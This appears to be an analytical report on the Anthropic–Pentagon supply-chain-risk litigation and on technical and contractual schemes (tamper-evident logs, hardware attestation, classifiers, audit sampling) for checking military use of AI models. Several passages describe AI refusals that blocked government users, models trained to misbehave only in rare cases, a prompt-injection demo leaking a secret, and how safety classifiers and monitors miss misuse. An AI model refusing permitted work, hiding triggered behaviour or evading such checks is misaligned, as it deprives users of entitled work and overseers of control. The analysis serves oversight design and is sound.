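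The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to purchasing across the federal government. Its definition of supply chain risk is broader, referring to "any person" instead of an adversary. It covers the risk that such a person may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product, so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation.

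Challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Jones Walker, a law firm, explains that those under the 2018 Act go straight to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. A company has 60 days to petition that court (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic could challenge the § 3252 designation in an ordinary trial court, along with President Trump's order that all agencies stop using its products and Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with the company. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. It had to win both to remove the supply-chain-risk label, because winning one would leave the other designation in force.

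### San Francisco: open disagreement is not sabotage

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the § 3252 designation. She called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment for constitutionally protected speech, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*. Her injunction restored the situation as it was before 27 February, but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers. The government appealed on 2 April without asking for an emergency stay. The two sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

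Lin entered final judgment for Anthropic on 27 August and cancelled the designation (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026). Anthropic won its claims on free speech, its right to notice before a penalty, and the limits of § 3252. It lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and some of its claims against individual agencies.

The Pentagon based its case under § 3252 on a four-page memorandum by its negotiator, Emil Michael. He argued that contract terms stricter than the law gave Anthropic "an operational veto", and that this alone met the definition of a supply-chain risk. Lin held that the statute is aimed at "covert acts or hacks", whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. She reasoned that many defence software companies could hide something harmful in an update, and that Anthropic differed from them only in having asked the Pentagon questions and publicly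 explained why it refused the new terms.

She added that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking "probing questions" or stubbornly insisting on its terms. Suppliers that cannot see logs depend on such questions. Michael had counted one against Anthropic in his memorandum, apparently a question about the Venezuela raid.

On free speech, Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions, partly because Michael had complained in a memorandum of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the criticism. It argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term was reason enough to act. Lin replied that the Pentagon had tolerated the two bans for two years and had recorded no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

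Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and criticised them in the same public statement, so the timing cannot show which of the two provoked Hegseth. The government's later behaviour is stronger evidence of its motive. Michael wrote to Anthropic about a nearly finished deal the day after Hegseth signed the designation. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the Pentagon's National Security Agency began using Anthropic's new Mythos model. Officials who really feared sabotage would hardly have done either. But this behaviour would also fit an attempt to punish Anthropic for refusing the terms, and the D.C. Circuit later treated the refusal as the real cause of the designation.

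The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Its rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was still negotiating with the company. Hegseth's notices to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measure, even the obvious one of no longer buying Claude.

Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, also found that Anthropic should have received notice and a chance to respond before the penalties took effect. She drew on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Anthropic had learned the factual basis for its designation only by suing. Lin thought an earlier exchange could have corrected a basic error in Michael's memorandum, which assumed that Anthropic could access a model after delivery.

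Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the Pentagon in the other case, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the supplier of an essential system "reserves control over lawful military uses". The D.C. Circuit had already shown more sympathy for this concern.

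### Washington: the refusal of a stay

On 8 April a panel of three judges, Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, declined to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered the case. MeriTalk quotes them weighing what they considered a fairly limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained vital AI during a war. Anthropic had estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

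The order also described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The panel did agree to hear the case quickly. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that, at the argument on 19 May, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs. Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026).

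### The majority's argument and Henderson's dissent

On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it and Henderson dissented. The fullest analysis of the judges' reasoning comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

The majority began with the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic had argued that the word must imply ill intent because Congress wrote the 2018 Act to stop hostile states and other bad actors. Katsas read the word as meaning only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On that reading, a company manipulates its model by training it to refuse a task, even if the company announces the refusal in advance and has good reasons for it.

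Henderson applied the same rules of interpretation, also considered the law's legislative history, and reached the opposite result. She concluded that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". The text offers some support for both readings. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage, and judges often read such a phrase as covering only similar acts. But the list also includes extracting data, which people do for many reasons, and Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs.

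The majority then read "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". On that reading, Claude denies the user a function when it refuses a request. Under Henderson's interpretation, the argument would fail before this step. If manipulation requires deception, a limit that both sides can read in the contract is not manipulation, even if it denies the user a function.

The majority concluded from these two definitions that the statute concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Henderson objected that this turns a law about risks into one about ordinary contract terms. Under the majority's definition, a contractor that is "willing and able to enforce" a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

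The definitions could cover even the user limit in Bitmanagement's licence to the US Navy for naval-base software. The licence let only 20 people use the program at once, and a tracking application was supposed to enforce the cap. Such a cap "controls" the program and "declines to allow" a twenty-first user. The majority could answer that a defense secretary must also find a risk to national security, and that no secretary would find one in a cap on users. That is probably true, but suppliers would then depend on the secretary's judgment for protection that Henderson would have found in the statute.

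The majority then applied its definitions to Claude. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that Anthropic builds in restrictions on what the model will do, and that these had more than once blocked something a government user wanted. It also mentioned a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. Lin had found that merely questioning a use gave no reason to suspect sabotage.

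The majority deferred to the Pentagon on how serious the danger was. It said that courts owe "more deference" on questions involving national security assessments, and that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority left it to the president and the secretary to weigh that danger against others.

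Henderson's dissent dealt only with the definition and did not directly answer the point about deference, but her reading would make deference matter much less. Officials may know better than judges how likely a model is to fail in combat, but that expertise does not help them interpret the word "manipulate" in a statute. If the law does not cover open restrictions, officials cannot bring Anthropic under it by judging those restrictions dangerous.

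The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's support for regulating AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion. Lin had decided both questions the other way on much the same events, although she was reviewing a wider set of government actions, including Trump's order and Hegseth's ban.

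### How the judges treated the technical evidence

Much of the dispute concerned what Anthropic could do to Claude after delivery. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael told Lin that the company was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic answered with its "no kill switch" filing. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael did not repeat the claim and discussed only updates. The government eventually told Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". It was worried that Anthropic might deliver a replacement model with harmful behaviour trained into it.

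Lin pointed out that the Pentagon runs its own tests, using prompts that imitate the intended work, and decides when to install a replacement. The Pentagon had also audited the existing models for malicious changes but did not claim to have found any.

A few hundred test prompts will probably reveal whether a model refuses a common type of military request, but a model trained to misbehave only in rare circumstances could pass the same test. The government's concern about such hidden behavior was therefore reasonable, but it conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The only remaining difference was the government's distrust of Anthropic.

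The D.C. Circuit's majority relied on the refusals trained into Claude, not on any remote control of the model. That reasoning is compatible with Lin's findings, because a model that nobody can switch off remotely may still refuse an officer's request.

The evidence for this danger is weaker than the phrase "shutting down" suggests. A model that refuses one request normally still answers others. The best-documented government complaint about refusals came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and concerned commercial Claude, not the Claude Gov models that the Pentagon used.

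Claude's trained refusals were also separate from the two disputed bans, which existed only in the contract. Claude might refuse a harmless request that it misunderstood, and might help with a forbidden one. A general who fears unexpected refusals needs to know how often they happen in realistic tests, and he would not learn that by removing the two bans from the contract.

### What the ruling means for the design of contracts

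Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a supplier that can enforce its limits has the kind of control the majority described as manipulation. If the supplier gives up this control, it looks safer to the Pentagon but has to rely on the government's promise to follow the limits.

No court has applied the majority's definitions to the other arrangements that suppliers have tried. The table shows the probable results if one did, using the earlier example of an agency analyst who asks a model forty questions to build a file on a private citizen.

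| What the supplier has | Could it stop the analyst? | Exposure under the majority's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| A written ban and no technical control | No, but it could claim a breach if it found out | Uncertain, because the supplier cannot itself deny the military anything |
| Refusals trained in before delivery | Sometimes, if the model recognises the purpose | High, since the court upheld Anthropic's exclusion partly on this ground |
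| A classifier that the supplier runs and updates | Yes, if it compares requests over time | High, because the supplier controls the system during use |
| A right to suspend service | Yes, after it learns of the misuse | High, especially if it could interrupt an operation |
| A right to receive usage logs | No, but it could detect the misuse and complain | Uncertain, because logs block nothing but the statute mentions extracting data |
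| A government inspector who reads the logs on the classified network | Only if the inspector acts | Low, because the supplier neither controls the system nor receives data |

OpenAI says it runs its own classifiers. If so, it could block an officer's request during an operation, which seems to make it a clearer security risk under the majority's definitions than Anthropic was with Claude Gov. But the Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's arrangement, and the statute permits but does not require the secretary to exclude a supplier. OpenAI is therefore safe from exclusion as long as the Pentagon is content with how its safeguards work. The agreement may not protect it later, since the military had also used Claude under terms that included Anthropic's bans.

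A right to usage logs may be easier to defend than a right to block. A supplier that only reads logs does not refuse any use, so Henderson's phrase "willing and able to enforce" would not obviously describe it. But if motive does not matter, a Pentagon lawyer could argue that a supplier copying military prompts out of a classified network fits the statute's phrase "extract data". The supplier would reply that the contract allowed it. The contract could avoid most of this argument by having someone inside the network read the logs and report only a finding.

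After Anthropic's case, suppliers may decide not to ask for monitoring clauses at all, even if their lawyers think the clauses are legal, because they don't want to risk a dispute. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared being treated as Anthropic was, without findings or process.

### How far the ruling reaches

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's information systems, including those its contractors integrate. The court did not find that Anthropic had sabotaged anything or planned to. It also did not revive Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company, which the government conceded had no statutory basis. Lin's judgment still blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's wider ban.

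The majority ruled on a supplier that had both written bans and trained refusals, so it is unclear whether either would be enough alone. The 2018 Act also covers civilian agencies, so another department might try to use the same definitions against a supplier whose terms it dislikes.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors with no evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also cites the ruling's conflict with Lin's judgment. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's warning that American firms could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

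The case was still open in mid-November, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recorded no settlement. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably take the case, because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, but the split vote and Lin's contrary judgment make a rehearing more plausible than usual.

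The San Francisco case may also continue. Axios expected the government to appeal the August judgment (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from San Francisco, does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit. It could also accept both courts' readings of the statutes, since § 3252 requires an adversary and § 4713 does not. The two rulings' explanations of why the government acted are harder to reconcile.

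### The military's move away from Claude

While the courts deliberated, the Pentagon was replacing Anthropic's models, which a memorandum of 5 March had ordered its offices to remove within 180 days. On 10 September, just after that period ended, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off them, and he expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's Maven had switched months earlier.

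The Pentagon's dependence on Claude had therefore partly protected Anthropic, but only for about half a year, because by autumn the military had working substitutes. Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and that xAI's Grok was much faster than either ChatGPT or Claude, though he had a large stake in the switch succeeding.

One unnamed official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official blamed the gap mostly on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the models to their email. Better software around the new models might close much of that gap.

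Michael now says that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute. He said the leading model changes every month, so the Pentagon might have been tied to one that had fallen behind. His "number one idea" is to have several models, which also makes it easier to drop the next supplier that asks for the right to limit or check how its model is used.

Anthropic could not have prevented the move by winning in court. Lin said twice that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. If the full D.C. Circuit rules for Anthropic, military contractors could use Claude on defence work again, but the Pentagon would still not have to buy it or accept the two bans.

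## Technical schemes for checking use without exposing secrets

To check whether the military follows a use restriction, a supplier needs evidence of what people ask the model. On a classified network those requests are secret, and most of the supplier's staff are not allowed to read them. The arrangement least exposed to the D.C. Circuit's ruling is to have someone inside the network read the logs and report only a finding.

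Engineers have proposed tools that could make such a finding believable to an outsider. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into checking that declared uses follow the rules and checking that no uses were left undeclared. The paper is about states inspecting each other's AI, but a supplier has the same two jobs. Engineers have made much more progress on the first than on the second.

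### Logs that show tampering

Suppose the analyst's agency logs every request and agrees to let an auditor with a security clearance read the log at the end of the year. The supplier will worry that someone might delete the embarrassing entries first. A hash chain makes such a deletion detectable.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, called its hash. The same text always produces the same hash, a change of one letter produces a completely different one, and nobody can practically find two texts that share a hash. The logging software calculates each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

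- hash 1 = H(entry 1)
- hash 2 = H(hash 1, entry 2)
- hash 3 = H(hash 2, entry 3)

The latest hash therefore depends on every entry so far. If someone deletes entry 17, hash 17 and every later hash change.

This proves nothing if only the agency holds the chain, because the agency could delete the entry and recalculate the rest. So every evening the agency sends the supplier the latest hash, a string of perhaps 64 characters that commits the agency to that day's log. At the end of the year, the auditor recalculates the chain and checks the result against the supplier's copies. The supplier can't learn anything about the requests from the hashes, as long as the software mixes random data into each entry so that nobody can test a guess. Large logs usually store their hashes in a tree, which lets an auditor check one entry among 10 million with about 24 hashes.

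An operator might still show different logs to different readers, or present an old version as the current one. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) explains that readers can detect this by comparing what they received, or can rely on protected hardware that keeps track of the latest version. A more serious gap is that a hash chain shows only that nobody has altered the entries since the software recorded them, not that the software recorded every request.

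### Proof of which software ran

To know that the log is complete, the supplier must know what software is running on a machine it cannot inspect. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area called a trusted execution environment. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that this protects the program even from the hardware's owner, which matters when the owner is the party being inspected.

In hardware attestation, the processor calculates a hash of the program as it loads and signs the hash with a protected key that the manufacturer certifies as genuine. The supplier compares the signed hash with the hash of the software it delivered, and any change to the logging program or the classifier shows up as a mismatch. The approved program can check the model's weights in the same way before loading them.

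*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, built for chatbots on Amazon's cloud. The system gives users a signed proof that a named safety classifier screened an answer. The researchers altered the classifier's code in 10 trials, the proof in 100 and the answer in 100, and the check caught every change. Screening and answering took about a third longer on average. The machine cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one, though that meant 19 cents an hour instead of one. The language model ran elsewhere, so the test gives little idea of what protecting a large model would cost.

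Checking a proof took about five milliseconds. It needed no connection, so the agency could carry proofs out of an air-gapped network on a disk. The supplier could confirm from the proof alone that its classifier had been running. Each proof can also contain a hash of the request and the answer, so an auditor with the log could confirm that the classifier had screened a particular request.

The classifier may still perform poorly. Jin and colleagues warn against treating their proof as a proof of safety, and the content classifier in their test caught only 54% of unsafe messages. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) used mathematical analysis rather than trial attacks to examine three toxic-text classifiers, and found gaps in all of them.

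Attestation could also help a supplier detect whether anyone has retrained its model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside protected hardware, so that an auditor can trust the results without seeing the model or the private data. On a military network, such tests could show whether the model still refuses the requests it refused on delivery. Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's maker. Baker and colleagues consider untrusted chip makers a severe problem between rival states, but an American AI supplier and the Pentagon should find it easier to agree on one they both trust.

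### Sealing the prompts and the weights

A trusted execution environment also keeps data secret while the processor works on it, a practice called confidential computing. Companies mostly use it to protect customers' data from the service's operator. Apple and Meta already offer AI services built this way, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that in November 2026 OpenAI began a small pilot in which its most powerful models answer business customers' requests on sealed hardware meant to prevent its own engineers from seeing inside.

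A military that runs its own computers already keeps its prompts from the supplier. The supplier benefits because the weights can stay encrypted everywhere except inside the sealed area, as the same essay on private AI clouds notes. This would prevent copying and retraining, and it would also prevent the agency from running the model without the approved logging software.

Shiina and colleagues built CORDE, a system that combines sealed hardware with a tamper-evident log, and ran it on Microsoft's cloud. An AI agent in CORDE cannot send anything to an outside service until a separate sealed log has recorded the exact content, the recipient and the reason. The log numbers its entries consecutively, so a missing entry is obvious.

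The researchers gave the agent 723 tasks that involved simulated services such as Amazon and Spotify. Tasks took an average of 154.34 seconds with the log and 153.66 without it, a difference of 0.44%. All 13,402 requests that reached the outside services matched an entry in the log. In a separate test, the log accepted about 877 entries a second. Ten million requests a month would average about four a second, so recording them would not be a bottleneck.

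CORDE records what leaves the sealed area. A military version could use the same mechanism, but it would have to record users' requests as well. Shiina and colleagues assume that the operator will avoid anything its users could detect, because it needs their trust. That assumption fits a military badly, because an agency has less to lose if its supplier becomes suspicious than a company has if its customers do. If records disappear, the user sees an error, which may look like an ordinary crash. The contract would have to state what happens when logs go missing, or an agency could blame every gap on a server failure.

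*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also notes weaknesses in the hardware. Power use and timing can leak information from sealed areas, a greater concern when the inspected party keeps the machine in its own building. The paper also reports that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips. The largest models need many chips, whereas CORDE's test used one Nvidia chip and a fairly small model. OpenAI's pilot suggests that this obstacle is disappearing, but the company has given no date for a general release.

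### Summaries instead of prompts

A supplier can learn of a possible problem without reading the customer's requests. The safety signals OpenAI receives from its system for business customers contain only an alert's category and severity. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the customer sees the full alert and may share more to appeal or clarify what it was doing. A classified version might send the supplier one line a month, such as "domestic surveillance, high severity: 3". The supplier could then ask about those three cases under the contract.

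Summaries can also reveal secrets. Shiina and colleagues point out that repeated signals may together disclose more than any single one, and that OpenAI's design has yet to solve this problem. If alerts about weapons suddenly tripled, the supplier might guess that an operation was coming. The military could delay the reports and combine figures from many units, but then the supplier would learn of misuse later and know less about where it happened.

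Broad statistics on how people use a model are safer to release but rarely help with enforcement. A hundred forbidden requests among 10 million are 0.001% of the total, too few to notice in a chart of popular topics. Shiina and colleagues argue that investigators of rare failures or suspected abuse may need more context than these statistics provide.

CORDE's developers also demonstrated how an investigator might get that context. Using made-up data, they had a web page trick an AI agent into sending out a user's secret. The user found the request in the log and reported it without repeating the secret. Another AI agent then read the saved conversation inside the sealed area, identified the page that had caused the leak, and gave the service provider a report that omitted the secret. An auditor could ask such an agent a narrow question, such as whether forty requests all concerned the same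 person. But the agent could answer wrongly or include something it should have left out, so a cleared person would still have to check the report before it left the network.

Software updates are another difficulty. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists them among the open challenges of private safety checks. Every update changes the program's hash, so the supplier and the military would have to agree on the new version before it could pass attestation. This protects both sides from secret changes but slows urgent repairs.

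### What cleared reviewers could find

In the end, somebody has to read some of the requests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a civilian model for having outsiders do this kind of work, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are evaluating the company's safeguards and monitoring systems in a secure on-site environment. Auditors of military use would also need security clearances, and few people with clearances also understand AI and surveillance law. The time these people have for reading therefore limits what an audit can find.

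Suppose a military network handles 10 million requests in a month, of which 100 are forbidden. The auditors read a random 1%, or 100,000 requests. Each forbidden request has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 100 are left out is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The auditors have about a 63% chance of drawing at least one. To raise that to 95%, they would have to read about 3% of all requests.

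Alternatively, a classifier can screen every request, and auditors can read the ones it flags. Suppose there are 100 forbidden requests and about 10 million innocent ones, and the classifier catches 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. It would flag 95 forbidden requests and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged requests would be forbidden. Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when forbidden requests are this rare.

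| Method | Requests to read | Forbidden requests among them | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% sample | 100,000 | One on average | About 8,300 hours |
| Classifier with 0.1% false alarms | About 10,100 | 95 | About 840 hours |
| Classifier with 0.01% false alarms | About 1,100 | 95 | About 90 hours |

The classifier makes the audit feasible because reading its alarms would take about five full-time reviewers, compared with about fifty for the random sample. Anthropic says that human review of its own system's flags adds value because a person can confirm real misuse and clear false positives. But the reviewers in this audit would dismiss roughly 105 innocent requests for every forbidden one, and a tired reviewer could easily dismiss the forbidden one too.

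The supplier would also learn almost nothing from a count of raw alarms. Even with no misuse, the classifier would raise about 10,000 a month, and that number would typically vary by about 100 by chance. The supplier could not reliably distinguish the 95 alarms caused by real misuse from this variation. A useful summary has to count the cases that a reviewer has confirmed.

If the classifier blocked requests automatically, it would refuse about 10,000 lawful ones to stop 95. The D.C. Circuit's majority worried about this kind of unexpected refusal. On these figures, a military has good reason to prefer a classifier that selects requests for review, although review happens only after the model has answered.

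Real classifiers can be much less accurate. In the test by Jin and colleagues, the content classifier wrongly flagged about 11% of safe messages. With the same accuracy on the military network, it would raise 1.1 million false alarms and catch 54 of the 100 forbidden requests. It was a general-purpose program for screening chat, and a supplier could probably build a better one for a narrow rule. Nobody outside the companies and the Pentagon knows how accurate the classifiers on classified networks are.

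Random samples might turn up a kind of misuse that nobody trained the classifier to recognise, but they are weak evidence that misuse is absent. A 1% sample has only about a 5% chance of including any of the five forbidden requests that the classifier missed. Similarly, Baker and colleagues write that when states verify each other's compliance, methods that depend on sampling may fail to distinguish small violations from statistical noise.

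Sampling individual requests could also miss the pattern of the analyst with forty requests about one citizen. A 1% sample has a 33% chance of including at least one of the forty, but only a 6% chance of including two or more, and one request alone would not show the pattern. The auditors could instead pick 1% of users and read all their requests. They would then have only a 1% chance of picking the analyst, but would see the whole pattern if they did.

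Grouping the classifier's alarms by user works better than either kind of sample. Suppose 250,000 users make forty requests each. If false alarms were random, only two or three innocent users would set off three or more alarms, and one reviewer could look into all of them in a day. But false alarms are not random, since an investigator with a court order to trace a suspect's phone might set off the classifier all day.

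### What the requests leave out

If this investigator and the analyst type the same forty requests, a better classifier could not tell the two users apart, because the only difference is the court order. Comparing requests over time helps when the pattern itself is suspicious, as it may be with a cyberattack, but not when lawful and unlawful work follow the same pattern.

An auditor would therefore need records from outside the model. The contract could require users to enter a case number before certain searches, and the auditor could compare a sample of those numbers with the agency's legal files. This would probably catch an analyst acting alone. But if the agency's lawyers had approved the search on a reading of the law that the supplier rejects, the files would be in order, and the auditor would need authority to question the legal opinion.

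Someone also has to turn the contract's words into a rule that a classifier can apply. Baker and colleagues describe choosing technical rules that achieve a policy's aims as an unsolved challenge, separate from checking compliance with those rules. The supplier and the Pentagon might train different classifiers for "mass surveillance", and attestation would prove that the chosen one ran, regardless of whose interpretation it followed.

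People can also use a model's answers outside the system that produced them. An intelligence office might ask a model to summarise a month of intercepted messages, which the contract allows. Weeks later, another office could put the summary into software that ranks targets. The first system's log would show only permitted requests, and the supplier would have no log of the second system. Shiina and colleagues state explicitly that CORDE is not meant to control what recipients later do with disclosed data. The military could label documents that a model had helped to write, but the labels would help only if every later system kept them and somebody checked them.

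Checking logs still misses any use that was never logged. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that hardware issue receipts for the work AI chips do. A receipt could show that safeguards against a certain use, such as military use, were in place. Because a chip can do only a limited amount of work in a month, a full set of receipts could also show what it did not do. But the receipts cover only the chips the inspector knows about.

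Baker and colleagues suggest six layers of verification, so that one might catch a violation that another misses. They designed these layers for activities that occupy thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. But a use forbidden by a military contract may need only one server for a few minutes.

| Layer | What it observes | Could it detect small-scale use? | State of development |
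|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip's own traces of its work | Perhaps, on known machines | Technical problems unsolved |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Perhaps, on known machines | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Physical signs such as power use | Unlikely, because it falls within the margin of error | Sensors and analysis need more work |
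| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know and report | Unreliable when few people are involved | Ready to set up |
| Interviews | What staff tell inspectors | Unreliable when few people are involved | Ready to set up |
| National intelligence | What spies and intercepts reveal | Unreliable when few people are involved | In use between states |

A supplier can hardly spy on its own government, so the last layer is unavailable to it. Whistleblower programmes look more promising, since leaks and staff reports did more than any technical check to expose the Israeli archive of phone calls. On a classified network, such a programme would need someone with security clearance to whom staff could lawfully report a breach, and who was allowed to tell the supplier that one had occurred.

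Encrypted weights would protect a supplier against unlogged use of its model better than any of these layers, but the agency could still give the same work to an open-weight model it already holds. Doing so would not breach the supplier's contract, which covers only the supplier's own product. If the agency compiled the file on the citizen this way, the auditor could still truthfully report that nobody had used the supplier's model to track the citizen.

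## Proposals to put the checking into law and procurement rules

An auditor can read the logs of a classified network only if the military grants access. A supplier has to negotiate for that access, but Congress could require it by law, and procurement officials could write it into standard contracts. In 2026, lawmakers and officials proposed several rules for buying AI, but most would help the government check its suppliers and do little to help anyone check the military.

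### What suppliers would have to report

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, Vincent reports. The four agreements of 2025 would qualify if the Pentagon counted their $200 million ceilings, but might not if it counted only the money it had spent.

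These companies would have to describe their security practices and disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked. They would have to certify at least once every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. They would also have to report any theft of model weights within 72 hours of discovering it, and any serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem was material.

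Banks said the Pentagon needs this "visibility" to stop insider threats. That is a fair aim, since a military that relies on a model should know if a spy has copied or tampered with it. But the bill, as Vincent describes it, would provide information only to the Pentagon, and suppliers would learn nothing about how the military uses their models. The analyst who makes forty requests to build a file on a citizen would not trigger a report, because the model would be working normally and the misconduct would be the agency's.

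The reporting duty also has a gap on classified networks, because a company can report only what it discovers. If a model began evading its safeguards on an air-gapped network, a supplier without access to the logs would not notice, and the seven-day reporting period would never start. A supplier could reasonably cite the bill as a reason for the government to let some of the supplier's cleared staff see how the model behaves there.

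### The General Services Administration's AI clause

GSA, the central purchasing office, spent most of 2026 working on a standard contract clause for AI. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for as long as the contract lasted. In January, Hegseth had ordered similar wording for military contracts.

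The draft also covered refusals, which OpenAI's published contract language had left unsettled. It would have barred an AI system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but would not have required the supplier to retrain the model to comply. A classifier that enforced the supplier's usage policy would therefore have had to let lawful requests through. The draft might still have allowed refusals trained into the model's weights, even if they came from the same policy.

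This draft would have made it very hard for a supplier to learn of misuse. The government would own the prompts, answers and logs. The supplier's staff could look at them only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and the government would see a record each time they did. The supplier could not use the data to inform its "operations or other business decisions", which arguably include suspending an abusive customer. It would have to give the government tools to keep detailed records of the government's own use, but an agency that logged all forty of the analyst's requests would have had no duty to show the log to the supplier.

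GSA published a revised draft in June and took comments until 3 August (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). The revision narrowed the sweeping licence (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower version.

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a departure from its regulations that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause took effect on 19 October, but that contracting officers could use it immediately and add it to existing contracts. Will's account of the final text mentions neither the "any lawful Government purpose" licence nor the ban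 on refusals, so GSA may have dropped both.

Suppliers still have little protection for their own usage limits. The final clause overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The government may also suspend its use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. Suppliers have seven days to report any material change that substantially weakens a model's guardrails or performance.

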